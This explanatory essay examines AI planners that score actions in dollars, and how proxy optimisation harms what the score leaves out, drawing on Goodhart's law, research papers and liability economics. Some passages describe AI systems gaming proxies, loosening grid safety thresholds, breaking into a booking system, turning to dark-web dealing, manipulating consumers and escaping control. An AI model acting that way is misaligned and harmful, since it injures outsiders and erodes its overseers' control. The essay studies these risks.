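# Scoring AI-proposed actions in dollars, and the harms that have no price

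## How a system that ranks actions by money works

An AI system can decide what to do by estimating how much money each action would make and taking the one with the highest estimate. Online marketplaces already rank advertisements partly this way, and a firm could use the same rule to make purchases or run a plant. The estimate, called a *dollar score*, is the predicted change in someone's money if the system takes the action. Money serves as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. But an action can hurt people without the harm appearing in the accounts used to calculate the score.

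Such a system has three parts. A *planner* proposes actions, a *scorer* rates them, and an *actor* carries out the highest-rated one.

### The loop

In each round, the planner receives a description of the situation, such as a factory spending too much on cleaning metal parts, and lists candidate actions. The scorer takes these one at a time, predicts the consequences of each, and converts the prediction into a single dollar amount. The actor carries out the action with the largest amount, for example by placing an order or changing a valve setting. The results go into the next description of the situation, and the planner starts again.

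The actor uses only the order of the scores. If the scorer overrates every plan by $1m, the same plan still comes first. Leaving out a harm that every plan on the list causes equally doesn't affect the choice either, but leaving out something that differs between plans distorts it. An action that the planner never proposes cannot be chosen, however good it is.

Language models have made this division of labour cheap to build, because one model can fill every role under different instructions. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models, includes a planner-executor pattern in which workers report back and the planner revises its plan. A design in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) comes closer to the loop above. One language model proposes actions, a second simulates the immediate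 reward and the next situation, and a third estimates the reward still to come. For each action the program computes

Q = r′ − λ + γV

where r′ is the simulated reward, λ a charge for each step, V the estimate of later reward and γ a discount factor that sets how much later reward counts. It then executes the action with the highest Q. The coding agent in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) works similarly: a model drafts several next actions, a guide scores them, and in the strictest setting the agent executes only the best one.

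Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three ways of organising an agent, using five models and a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that call for web browsing and file reading. One of them, the "planner-actor-rater" design, splits the work into three roles. The planner writes a short list of next steps and may not use tools or answer the question. The actor has the tools and follows the list. The rater marks the latest answer as done or not done, and gives a reason if it is not done. On the harder of the two levels tested, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of attempts correctly under this design and 56% as a single agent alternating between thought and action.

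That gap overstates what the rater contributes. The single agent had different tools from the three-part one. A planner and an executor with the same tools as the three-part agent, but no rater, reached 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% without the rater and 75% with it. Starace's rater also checks a finished answer rather than ranking proposed actions, and it doesn't use dollar values. The comparison is good evidence that people build agents with separate planning, acting and judging roles, and that such agents can work well.

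Systems that score actions in actual money are found in advertising. Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, describe one at eBay, where some sellers pay the platform a share of the sale price if a promoted item sells. For a fixed-price item, the expected revenue from showing it once is the chance of a sale times the price times the platform's share. With invented numbers, a $100 item with a 5% fee and a 2% chance of selling is worth 10 cents per showing, which the platform can compare with the figure for any other listing. eBay's final ranking combines revenue with other factors, such as relevance. *UGR* (2026) describes another shopping platform's ranking system, which multiplies an item's advertising value by a constant α and adds a separate recommendation score. The larger α is, the more recommendation quality a dollar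 of advertising can outweigh.

The language-model planners above do not score in dollars, and the dollar scorers rank listings, a much narrower task than ranking plans for a factory. Combining the two mostly means replacing the planner's estimate of value with an estimate in dollars. It is harder to know whether the resulting estimates would be any good, because eBay can learn from a great many past showings, while a factory may consider a given change only once.

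### What the score measures

Written out, the dollar score of an action a is

S(a) = E[W | a] − E[W | a₀]

Here W is wealth, E[W | a] is its average over the possible outcomes of taking a, weighted by their probabilities, and a₀ is whatever would happen otherwise. The score is the expected change in wealth given the action. Wealth in turn is a stream of payments squeezed into one number:

W = c₀ + c₁/(1 + r) + c₂/(1 + r)² + … + c_T/(1 + r)^T

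where c₀ is the net cash received now, c₁ the net cash a year from now and so on, r is the yearly discount rate, and T is the last year that counts.

The formula yields no number until someone has decided whose cash to count, over what period, and at what discount rate. For example, a hypothetical machine costs $1m today and saves $200,000 at the end of each of the next ten years. It scores +$0.54m at a discount rate of 5%, but −$0.16m at 20%. If the rate is 5% but only the first three years count, as a manager on a three-year contract might prefer, it scores −$0.46m. If the alternative is to do nothing, the system buys the machine only in the first case.

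Whose money the system counts makes a larger difference. It could count one firm's cash, the firm's share price, or the sum of everybody's gains and losses, including those of the neighbour whose well goes bad. The share price depends on what investors believe about future cash, so an announcement can raise it before the firm has earned anything, and a liability that investors haven't heard of doesn't lower it. People who build a system "to make money" usually have the firm's cash or share price in mind, but the argument that making money is good for the world depends on the sum over everybody. A fair amount of confusion about profit comes from switching between what the firm gains and what everybody gains.

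The baseline a₀ also needs care. Kocher and Arun found that the simple version of their score doesn't work for auctions, because once bidding on an item has reached $80, the platform's share of that $80 is safe whether or not anyone sees the listing again. They therefore credit the next showing only with the amount by which it should raise the price. This is still an approximation, because it ignores everything in the auction after that showing. *UGR* raises a related problem with the words "given the action". Records of past clicks depend on which items the old system displayed, so the predictions of a model fitted to those records can reflect the effects of the old policy rather than shoppers' preferences. A scorer has to predict what an action would cause, and past correlations may be a poor guide to that.

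### Three plans for a factory

Three terms from economics help describe what a score based on one firm's cash leaves out. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not in its price, such as smoke that drifts from a factory onto a neighbour's washing. A *non-market good* is something people value but do not buy and sell, such as a clean river or trust. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get or keep something. Economists can use it to put a sum on a non-market good, for example by working out what the people who use a river would pay to keep it clean.

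Suppose a factory owner asks a planner for ways to cut costs, and the planner returns three. Plan A changes the manufacturing process, Plan B dumps waste in a river, and Plan C switches to a solvent that no regulation covers. The example and its figures, which are in millions of dollars, are invented.

| Plan | Gain to the firm (the dollar score) | Harm to others | True net value |
|---|---|---|---|
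| A: change the process | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| B: dump waste in the river | 3.0 | 6 | −3.0 |
| C: switch to the unregulated solvent | 2.3 | 8 | −5.7 |

The score ranks the plans B, C, A, but their order by true net value is A, B, C. The score therefore puts the only plan that does more good than harm last. The actor carries out B, which leaves the firm $1m better off than A would have and the world as a whole $5m worse off.

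Plan C scores only $0.3m more than A but is $7.7m worse in total. If someone removes B from the list and changes nothing else, the actor picks C, which earns the firm less than B and hurts other people more.

The figures in the middle column are assumed. A real factory would not be billed for $6m of damage to a river, so a scorer based on the firm's accounts would have no entry to subtract. Counting everybody's money would correct the ranking in principle, but somebody would still have to find the figures.

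### Harm without a harmful aim

Each part of the factory's system did its job. The planner listed three plans that really do cut costs, the scorer calculated all three gains correctly, and the actor took the largest. An engineer inspecting the parts would find no fault and nothing resembling ill will toward people downstream. The harm came about because the calculation had no column for harm downstream, and better forecasts of the firm's cash would only make the choice of B more reliable. Adding an accurate model of the river to the scorer would not help by itself, because the score counts damage to the river only to the extent that it costs the firm money, such as through a fine or lost customers.

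Veedrac, a writer on the forum LessWrong, takes the same idea much further in the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. In the essay's story, a language model has no wants and no memory from one query to the next. A user asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model produces this script only because it is a good answer to the question. In the darker version of the story, the user runs the script, and the programs it creates improve and multiply until nobody can control them. Veedrac argues that the danger lies in how hard a process searches for whatever works, and that an agent is just a convenient tool for such a search to find.

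One commenter objected that the essay reads more like a story than an argument, and that it separates planning from acting too cleanly, since a real agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. Another pointed out that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is still a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because the task leaves so little room for clever solutions. That seems right, and it is a problem for dollar scores. Almost anything a person or a machine can do changes somebody's money, so the task of making money leaves about as much room for clever solutions as any task could.

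The essay's catastrophe is fictional and doesn't show how likely such an event is. The factory case relies only on the essay's more modest claim that a process can select a harmful action even if no part of it has a harmful aim, which ordinary arithmetic is enough to establish.

### Why use money at all

One good reason to score actions in dollars, and the first to consider, is that money provides a common unit. A manager can use it to choose between a quieter machine, a faster delivery and a smaller stock of spare parts, which share no natural scale. In a small example, the eBay work put auctions and fixed-price items on one list by expressing both as expected revenue. The platform previously had no comparable way to value them for advertising that charges per sale.

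Predictions about money can also be checked. If a scorer predicts that a plan will earn $2.0m and it earns $0.4m, the accounts will show the error, and someone can correct the scorer or switch it off. Kocher and Arun could test their ranking by giving some users the new version and others the old. They found revenue gains, along with statistically significant improvements in measures of user behaviour. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a design for agents that act on a set of values of their own. Its evaluator uses a language model instructed to pick the plan with the greatest expected "value gain". That may well be a better target than money, but no financial record can confirm that the gain took place.

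The deepest reason to use market prices is that they combine facts that thousands of people hold separately and that no planner could collect in time, an argument economists associate with Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a flood closes a copper mine. The price of copper rises, and a wiring manufacturer on another continent starts to use less of it without having heard of the flood. A scorer that uses market prices benefits from all that knowledge without having to gather it, so it would be foolish to have a language model guess how scarce copper is instead.

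The ranking depends on what the prices include. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, a blog post that defends the profit motive, says that profit shows how much value a firm produces as long as prices correctly reflect every externality. Prices may nearly do so for copper wire, but for plan B they are off by $6m.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued in *What failure looks like* that the condition will get harder to meet as AI improves. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful because a machine can try a huge number of strategies, but this helps more with goals that people can measure quickly than with goals that are hard to measure. For example, he wrote that corporations will deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit", and that eventually this will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.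 He predicted that people will notice such abuses for a while and correct the measure. In time, correcting it will become too complicated for human reasoning and will itself have to rely on trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure.

In Christiano's account, owners can be harmed too. He contrasts increasing one's wealth on paper with increasing one's effective control over resources, and he imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed something. If he is right, even the narrowest dollar score, which counts only one owner's wealth, can rise while that owner loses the control that the wealth was supposed to provide.

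The post's forecast is based on a mechanism, not data, and Christiano himself did not think the outcome likely. In the comments he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman objected there that the halfway state looks unstable, because people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo things like the manipulation of users for clicks. One might add that investors who are losing control of their money have a strong reason to investigate. These corrections depend largely on whether anyone can still tell that the measure has gone wrong. Dead fish below the factory would reveal the harm from plan B within weeks, but plan C could run for years before anyone connected the solvent with the people it was making ill.

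## Why maximizing an incomplete score damages what it leaves out

In the factory example, a harmful plan got the highest dollar score because the invented figures made dumping waste the most profitable option. With other figures, a harmless plan could have scored highest, so the example can't show whether an incomplete score does damage in general. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses that question with a mathematical model.

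In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, called *attributes*, such as income, clean water and free time. More of any attribute is better, and a utility function U measures how good a combination of them is for the person. The person can only change the world through a robot, the paper's word for any AI system. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. A dollar score for one firm is the case where J is 1 and the included attribute is the firm's money.

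Resources limit what the robot can do. A function C, which rises with every attribute, measures how much of the resources a combination of attributes uses, and only combinations with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually and, by assumption, eventually pushes the proxy as high as the resources allow.

### Where the omitted attributes end up

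Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute in it. If the world settles into a final state as the robot works, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the proxy leaves out clean water, and clean water is still above its floor in the final state. The robot could then lower it slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the old state cannot have been the final one.

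The argument doesn't depend on how much is lost for each gain in the proxy. The robot will drain a lake to earn one more cent, because that raises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising, but point out that the end state may not be bad. A town that loses its last typewriter repairer has lost something a few people valued, but it may still be much better off than before.

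Theorem 2 covers the more serious case, in which utility itself falls below any chosen level. It requires two conditions. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be *compact*, which here means that the set includes its own edges and every attribute stays within finite limits. Second, an omitted attribute must have a minimum low enough for its fall to matter. When both conditions hold, maximizing the proxy eventually takes utility below the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses.

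The reasoning resembles the first proof. Among the states that reach the chosen level of utility, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Any state with a higher proxy value must fall below the chosen level of utility, and the robot ends up in such a state.

Compactness fails, for example, when utility is x + y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy includes only x. The robot can move from (5, 5) to (1005, −995) and beyond, yet utility stays at 10, because one unit of x always makes up for one unit of y. Real trades usually get worse as they continue. A fourth holiday home is worth less to its owner than the first, and the last clean well in a valley is worth more than the twentieth. The paper describes this with an attribute's *sensitivity*, which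 is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on raising it. If each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows, and some further technical conditions hold, the collections are compact.

### A score that works until it doesn't

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

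The table shows one possible path, from a starting point chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Every attribute stays at zero or above, because a negative value, once squared, would count as a use of resources. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
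| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first half of the path, the proxy rises from 2 to 10 and utility rises from 16 to 20. Utility rises because revenue starts so low that a little attention to it does more good than the same attention to diversity. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the four sensitivities are equal and utility reaches its maximum. After that, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls, and by the third row utility has lost all its early gains. The tradeoff is worst in the last stretch, where the proxy gains 1% and utility loses 12%.

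When attributes cannot fall below zero, the damage stops at 14.1. The losses could be unlimited, as in Theorem 2, only if an attribute could fall much further, as when a community goes from having little trust to open hostility.

Early success therefore doesn't show that a score is safe. A trial that ended at the second row would correctly show both revenue and utility rising, and nothing unusual happens to the proxy as it passes 10 on its way to 14. In eBay's test of its revenue-based ranking, revenue and measures of user behaviour improved together. The test is good evidence about the range of rankings it covered, but it can't show what would happen if the company pushed much harder on revenue.

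### Picking the best plan from a list

The factory's planner writes a list of plans, and the actor takes the top one. This procedure is milder than searching every feasible state of the world, so the amount of harm it causes is worth calculating.

Suppose that the profit and the hidden harm of the planner's proposals are jointly normal, meaning that a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud, densest in the middle. Let ρ be the correlation between them, μ the average harm and σ the standard deviation of harm. The statisticians David and Galambos worked out what to expect of the plan with the highest profit, in a result that *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates. Applied to the factory, it gives

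expected harm of the top plan = μ + ρσz

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the top profit on the list exceeds the average, in expectation. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing z, lists 1.54 for 10 plans. For longer lists, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for 1,000 plans.

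With a correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of $1m, the top plan of 10 carries 0.3 × 1.54 × $1m, or about $0.46m, more harm than the average plan. The top plan of 1,000 carries about $0.97m more. Making the list a hundred times as long only about doubles the effect, and a list of a million plans would bring it to $1.46m. Repeating the choice matters more than lengthening the list. A factory that picks the top plan of 10 every week would do about $24m more harm in a year than one that picks at random, if the weekly harms add up.

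Choosing the top-scoring plan increases harm only if score and harm are positively correlated. If the correlation is zero, the top plan is on average no more harmful than any other, however long the list. If it is −0.3, the top plan of 10 does $0.46m less harm than average, which could happen if the cheapest plans are mostly ones that save fuel and so cut smoke as well.

More harm than average doesn't have to mean a worse result overall either, because the top plan also brings more profit. If profit has a standard deviation of $1m too, the best of 10 earns $1.54m more than average and does $0.46m more harm. If profit varies by only $0.2m, the extra profit is $0.31m and people as a whole lose $0.15m. With 1,000 plans they lose $0.32m. Under these assumptions, choosing by profit is worse than choosing at random exactly when ρσ is larger than the standard deviation of profit. A dollar score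 is therefore most dangerous where the plans differ little in what they earn and a great deal in what they do to others. (All this takes the profit estimates to be accurate, and errors in them cause further trouble.)

### Goodhart's law and the rare disaster

These results are versions of *Goodhart's law*. In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

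*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves for several cases that whether the law does real damage depends on the distribution of the error in the measure. The measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. For a dollar score, M is the firm's profit, G is the net value to everybody, and ξ is the harm that others bear. In the *weak* form of the law, increasing M further no longer increases G, while in the *strong* form it reduces G. Strong cases arise when the error has a heavier *tail* than the goal, meaning extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal.

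The paper gives a rough threshold for heavy tails. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1%, as in taking the best of 100 plans, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Suppose one plan in 1,000 does $1bn of hidden damage and is also the most profitable plan on any list that includes it. A list of 10 has a 1% chance of including such a plan, so the expected damage is about $10m. A list of 1,000 has a 63% chance, so the expected damage is about $630m. The longer list doubled the extra harm in the normal-distribution case, but here it multiplies the harm by more than sixty. Industrial harm is probably closer to this example, since most changes to a process do little harm but a few do severe harm, such as poisoning a town.

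El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. This is odd for a dollar score, because it implies that very harmful plans are on average no worse for the world than harmless ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, they find that the goal keeps rising without limit as the measure does, even though their correlation among the top options shrinks to zero. They call this outcome *benign*.

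In their other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. If only options above a cut-off m are kept, the average goal among them shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the cut-off reduces that average to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the goal shrink faster here, so a rule of thumb such as "heavy tails are bad" can mislead when harm and value depend on each other.

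### Do the premises hold?

Theorem 1 applies only if every omitted attribute competes with the proxy for resources, and many don't. A bolt factory can't usually raise its profit by damaging a coral reef on the other side of the world, so its purchasing system will leave the reef alone. Such exceptions are rarer for money than for most proxies, though, because a system that maximizes dollars can use anything that somebody will buy, whereas one that maximizes the number of bolts can use things like steel and machine time. If the factory is wasteful, changes like plan A can also raise profit without taking anything from anybody, so the theorem doesn't apply until those improvements run out.

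Some omitted goods rise with profit. A seller who wants customers to come back has a reason to be honest, and a company whose machines leak less solvent buys less of it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) considers this possibility in a model adapted from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and an evaluator scores only some of them. The agent responds partly to the evaluation, with weight λ, and partly to what its designers actually want, with weight 1 − λ. The paper proves that, in this model, the unscored qualities get less effort than they should.

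Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between cutting costs and preventing pollution. The two goals are equally valuable, and the result of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. The best division is 50 hours each. If the evaluator scores only cost-cutting and λ is one half, the agent spends 80 hours cutting costs and 20 preventing pollution. An agent with no aim except the score (the limiting case, λ = 1) spends no time preventing pollution.

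Wang and Huang argue that when effort on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, the shortfall shrinks but doesn't disappear unless every unscored quality is perfectly tied to the scored ones. This seems right, but their proof sets no minimum size for the shortfall, which can be tiny. For example, a firm whose customers live downstream may look after the river almost as well as it should.

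Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has, because tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If a fixed fraction of pairs creates a new quality to check, as they assume, the share of qualities checked falls toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. But this calculation treats every quality as equally important, and most unchecked pairs of factory tools may be harmless.

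Real systems also stop well short of the maximum. That matters because, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues, the risk of catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, not incompetence. The paper notes that most known cases of systems exploiting a flawed objective were benign. Its example is a coding agent that runs software for a power grid and tries to reduce the number of outages. An incompetent agent would hardly get a change accepted, but a very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns and loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them.

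The main theorem applies to an objective that the designer fixes in advance and that judges only outcomes. To keep a highly capable agent above a safety threshold, the designer must supply at least D/p bits of information about what people want. Here p is the chance that such an agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the easiest outcome and averaged over possible environments. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the result of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal.

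Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount is prohibitive, but that depends on p, which nobody has measured. A threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary-goal result of 0.01 give a D of 2.3 bits. The bound is then about 300 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, if p is one in a million, and about 300 terabytes if p is one in a quadrillion.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Under this assumption, learning that people dislike dead fish in one river wouldn't help predict whether they dislike them in the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into clusters and those within each cluster are equally good. They argue that a cluster may be about as hard to reach as a single outcome in it. That is doubtful for a broad cluster such as "the river stays clean".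 A capable system could almost always reach it, and the bound is then only a few bits.

### Stopping before the turn

If moderate optimization helps and extreme optimization harms, the obvious response is to stop in between. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information a designer can supply, optimizing some proxy by some limited amount will beat the best result available without any information, provided that the uninformed options are not all equally good. The theorem does not show how to find that stopping point.

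Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimizing a measure starts to do harm. Finding that point would require knowing how the measure's errors are distributed, especially the extreme ones. An error is the difference between the measure and the true goal, and no one can write the true goal as a formula, or they wouldn't need a proxy. Training adds more errors, because a model learns from limited data and never fully satisfies even the objective its designers specified. Maier and colleagues consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow in any direction the objective leaves open. They call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize such systems.

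The argument gives more reason to doubt that a limit is safe than guidance on where to set it. If no one can locate the breaking point, no one can prove that a given limit is below it, although a lower limit is more likely to be. The claim about the default is also a judgment about which distributions are common, and the theorems that Maier and colleagues cite don't settle that. For a dollar score in a single factory, the true goal may be clear enough to measure roughly, for example by testing the river.

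Such measurement could at least reveal the turn as it happens. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning, proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent results. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift toward zero or below is a warning. In the table above, the correlation would be close to 1 up to the second row and would turn negative after a delay that depends on the length of the window. A negative value is more informative than a fall toward zero, which can be a false alarm because in the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi the correlation fades while the goal is still rising.

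The method also needs a figure for the true reward at every step. Weekly water samples could supply one for plan B, but not for the slow harm of plan C.

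## Costs that fall on other people

The factory's owner could measure plan B's damage with weekly water samples, but the dollar score would stay the same. The score counts the firm's money, so it includes harm to people downstream only if somebody makes the firm pay for it. Courts and regulators exist partly to do this, and anyone who trusts a profit-seeking system to behave well is relying on them.

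### Why the accounts leave a harm out

The simplest reason is that nobody owns what the firm damages. If a fishing company owned the river, it could sue the factory or sell it permission to dump, and either way the factory would have a cost to record. Most rivers and nearly all wild fish have no owner, so there is no cost to record. A government can claim damages for the public, but only where a law allows it and an official thinks the case is worth bringing.

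Sometimes many victims have a good claim, but each has lost too little to pursue it. If the $6m of harm from plan B falls evenly on 100,000 people, each loses $60, and nobody would hire a lawyer to recover that. Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everybody with the same complaint, can help, but someone still has to find the victims and organise the case. People who haven't been born yet can't sue, and even if they sue later, the delay reduces how much the payment counts in today's score. At a discount rate of 5%, an $8m payment due in 30 years lowers the score by only $1.85m, or by nothing if the scorer stops counting after ten years.

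Plan C has a different advantage in that it is lawful. No regulation covers the solvent, so the firm would expect no fine. In many countries, people made ill by the solvent could still sue for compensation, but they would have to prove that it caused their illness. That can be impossible even when the total harm is known. Suppose a town would normally have 100 cases of some cancer over a decade, and the solvent raises the number to 120. Each patient can then show only a 17% chance that the solvent was the cause. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 120 patients lose, and the firm pays nothing for the 20 cancers it caused. If it had caused 101 extra cases, each patient could show a chance just over 50%, and the firm would pay for all 201 cases.

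Finally, the loss can be larger than everything the firm owns. However much a court awards, it cannot collect more than the firm has.

### Losses that only move money

Some losses to outsiders are matched by equal gains to somebody else, so the world as a whole is no worse off. Suppose plan A lets the factory sell its bolts more cheaply, and a rival has to match the new price. The rival loses $1m, and its customers keep that $1m. Economists call a loss that comes only from a change in price a *pecuniary externality*. Pollution is different because it destroys something. When it kills the fish below the factory, nobody else gains those fish.

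Correcting the score requires this distinction. A scorer that subtracted every loss to outsiders would lower plan A's score from $2.0m to $1.0m because of the rival's loss, treating ordinary competition like pollution. Adding the customers' gain brings the score back to $2.0m.

Real cases often combine a transfer from one person to another with a loss to people overall. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant carried out the country's first known autonomous AI hack, and a stranger lost a place on the waiting list. The place went to someone else, so the overall loss consists of the repairs to the booking system and other customers' reduced trust in waiting lists.

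Transfers of money can still do harm. Theft only moves money, but when it is profitable, thieves spend their time on it and other people spend money on locks. Adding up dollars also leaves out who loses them, and $1,000 usually matters more to a poor family than to a large firm.

### A fine as a price

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that people decide whether to break a law much as they decide other things, by weighing the gain against the likely penalty. Applied to a dollar score, this gives

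S = G − p × min(F, A)

where G is the gain from the action, p the chance that the firm has to pay, F the fine or damages, and A everything the firm owns that a court could seize. The expression min(F, A) means the smaller of the two.

Becker's model fits a dollar scorer almost exactly, though it simplifies human beings a good deal. The score is an average over outcomes, so a 10% chance of a $10m fine counts the same as a certain fine of $1m. Most people would feel a difference between the two, and many would be ashamed of poisoning a river, whatever the fine.

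Suppose plan B carries a 10% chance of a $5m fine. The expected fine is $0.5m, which lowers B's score from $3.0m to $2.5m, still above plan A's $2.0m. B falls below A only if the expected fine exceeds $1m, which at a 10% chance requires a fine of more than $10m. If the firm owns only $8m, it can't pay a fine that large. The expected fine can then lower B's score by at most 10% of $8m, or $0.8m, which leaves B at $2.2m, still ahead of A.

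However, B would no longer come first, because plan C scores $2.3m and the fine does not reduce that score. Any fine above $7m therefore makes the factory switch from the river plan to the solvent plan, which raises the harm to others from $6m to $8m, although an official who inspected only the river would report that the fine had worked.

Becker also concluded that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more, because catching offenders is much more expensive than collecting fines. In the simplest version of the theory, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, which for plan B is $6m ÷ 0.1, or $60m. For a firm rich enough to pay that fine, B scores −$3.0m, which is its true net value.

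A large fine also makes it more valuable to hide the dumping. If dumping at night halves the chance of having to pay, it saves the firm an expected $0.25m when the fine is $5m and $3m when the fine is $60m. With the larger fine, B beats A again only if the firm gets the chance below 1.7%. That is hard when the dumping leaves a river full of dead fish, but it may be easy when the waste leaks slowly into groundwater.

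### When the firm cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that *judgment-proof* defendants, whose assets cannot cover everything a court awards, take too little care. He also showed that they have less reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise leave to their victims.

The table applies this to a firm with $8m that faces three risks with the same expected harm, assuming that a court always finds the firm liable.

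| Harm if the accident happens | Chance | Expected harm to others | Expected payment by the firm | Share of the harm in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 10% | $400,000 | $400,000 | 100% |
| $40m | 1% | $400,000 | $80,000 | 20% |
| $4bn | 0.01% | $400,000 | $800 | 0.2% |

A dollar scorer would recommend spending up to $400,000 to remove the first risk and no more than $800 to remove the last. As disasters get bigger, the firm has to count a smaller fraction of the harm. A plan that replaced frequent small spills with a rare enormous one would even raise the score without making the factory safer.

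Something similar happened in West Virginia in January 2014, when a tank owned by Freedom Industries leaked a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River and about 300,000 people lost their drinking water. The company filed for bankruptcy eight days later.

Large firms can put themselves in the same position by moving a dangerous process into a subsidiary that owns very little, because a court can usually seize only what the subsidiary owns. Setting up such a subsidiary is one more inexpensive candidate action for a planner that lists ways to raise a dollar score.

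The cap also falls as a firm loses money. A firm that had $8m and has lost $7.5m risks only its last $0.5m by breaking the law. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of simulated companies, many of which went bankrupt. They report that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available ways to recover them are often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The result fits Shavell's argument, although an agent could also behave this way because it was told to make money and its lawful methods have failed.

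### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

A lawyer might reply that the law has long had remedies for these gaps, and that a fair test of dollar scores should include those remedies.

*Strict liability* requires a firm to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims then have one less thing to prove, which raises p. In the factory example, with an $8m award, raising the chance of payment from 10% to anything above 12.5% would make plan B score lower than plan A. Strict liability doesn't help the cancer patients, who could perhaps show that the factory was careless but can't show that it made them ill.

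Shavell also found that strict liability can work less well than a negligence rule when the firm cannot pay in full. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing. Suppose a $0.5m safeguard cuts the chance of a $100m accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1m of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves the firm an expected 1% of its assets, so a dollar scorer would buy it only if the firm owned more than $50m. Under negligence, the safeguard removes the 2% risk of paying, so a firm with more than $25m would buy it. A firm with $8m wouldn't buy it under either rule.

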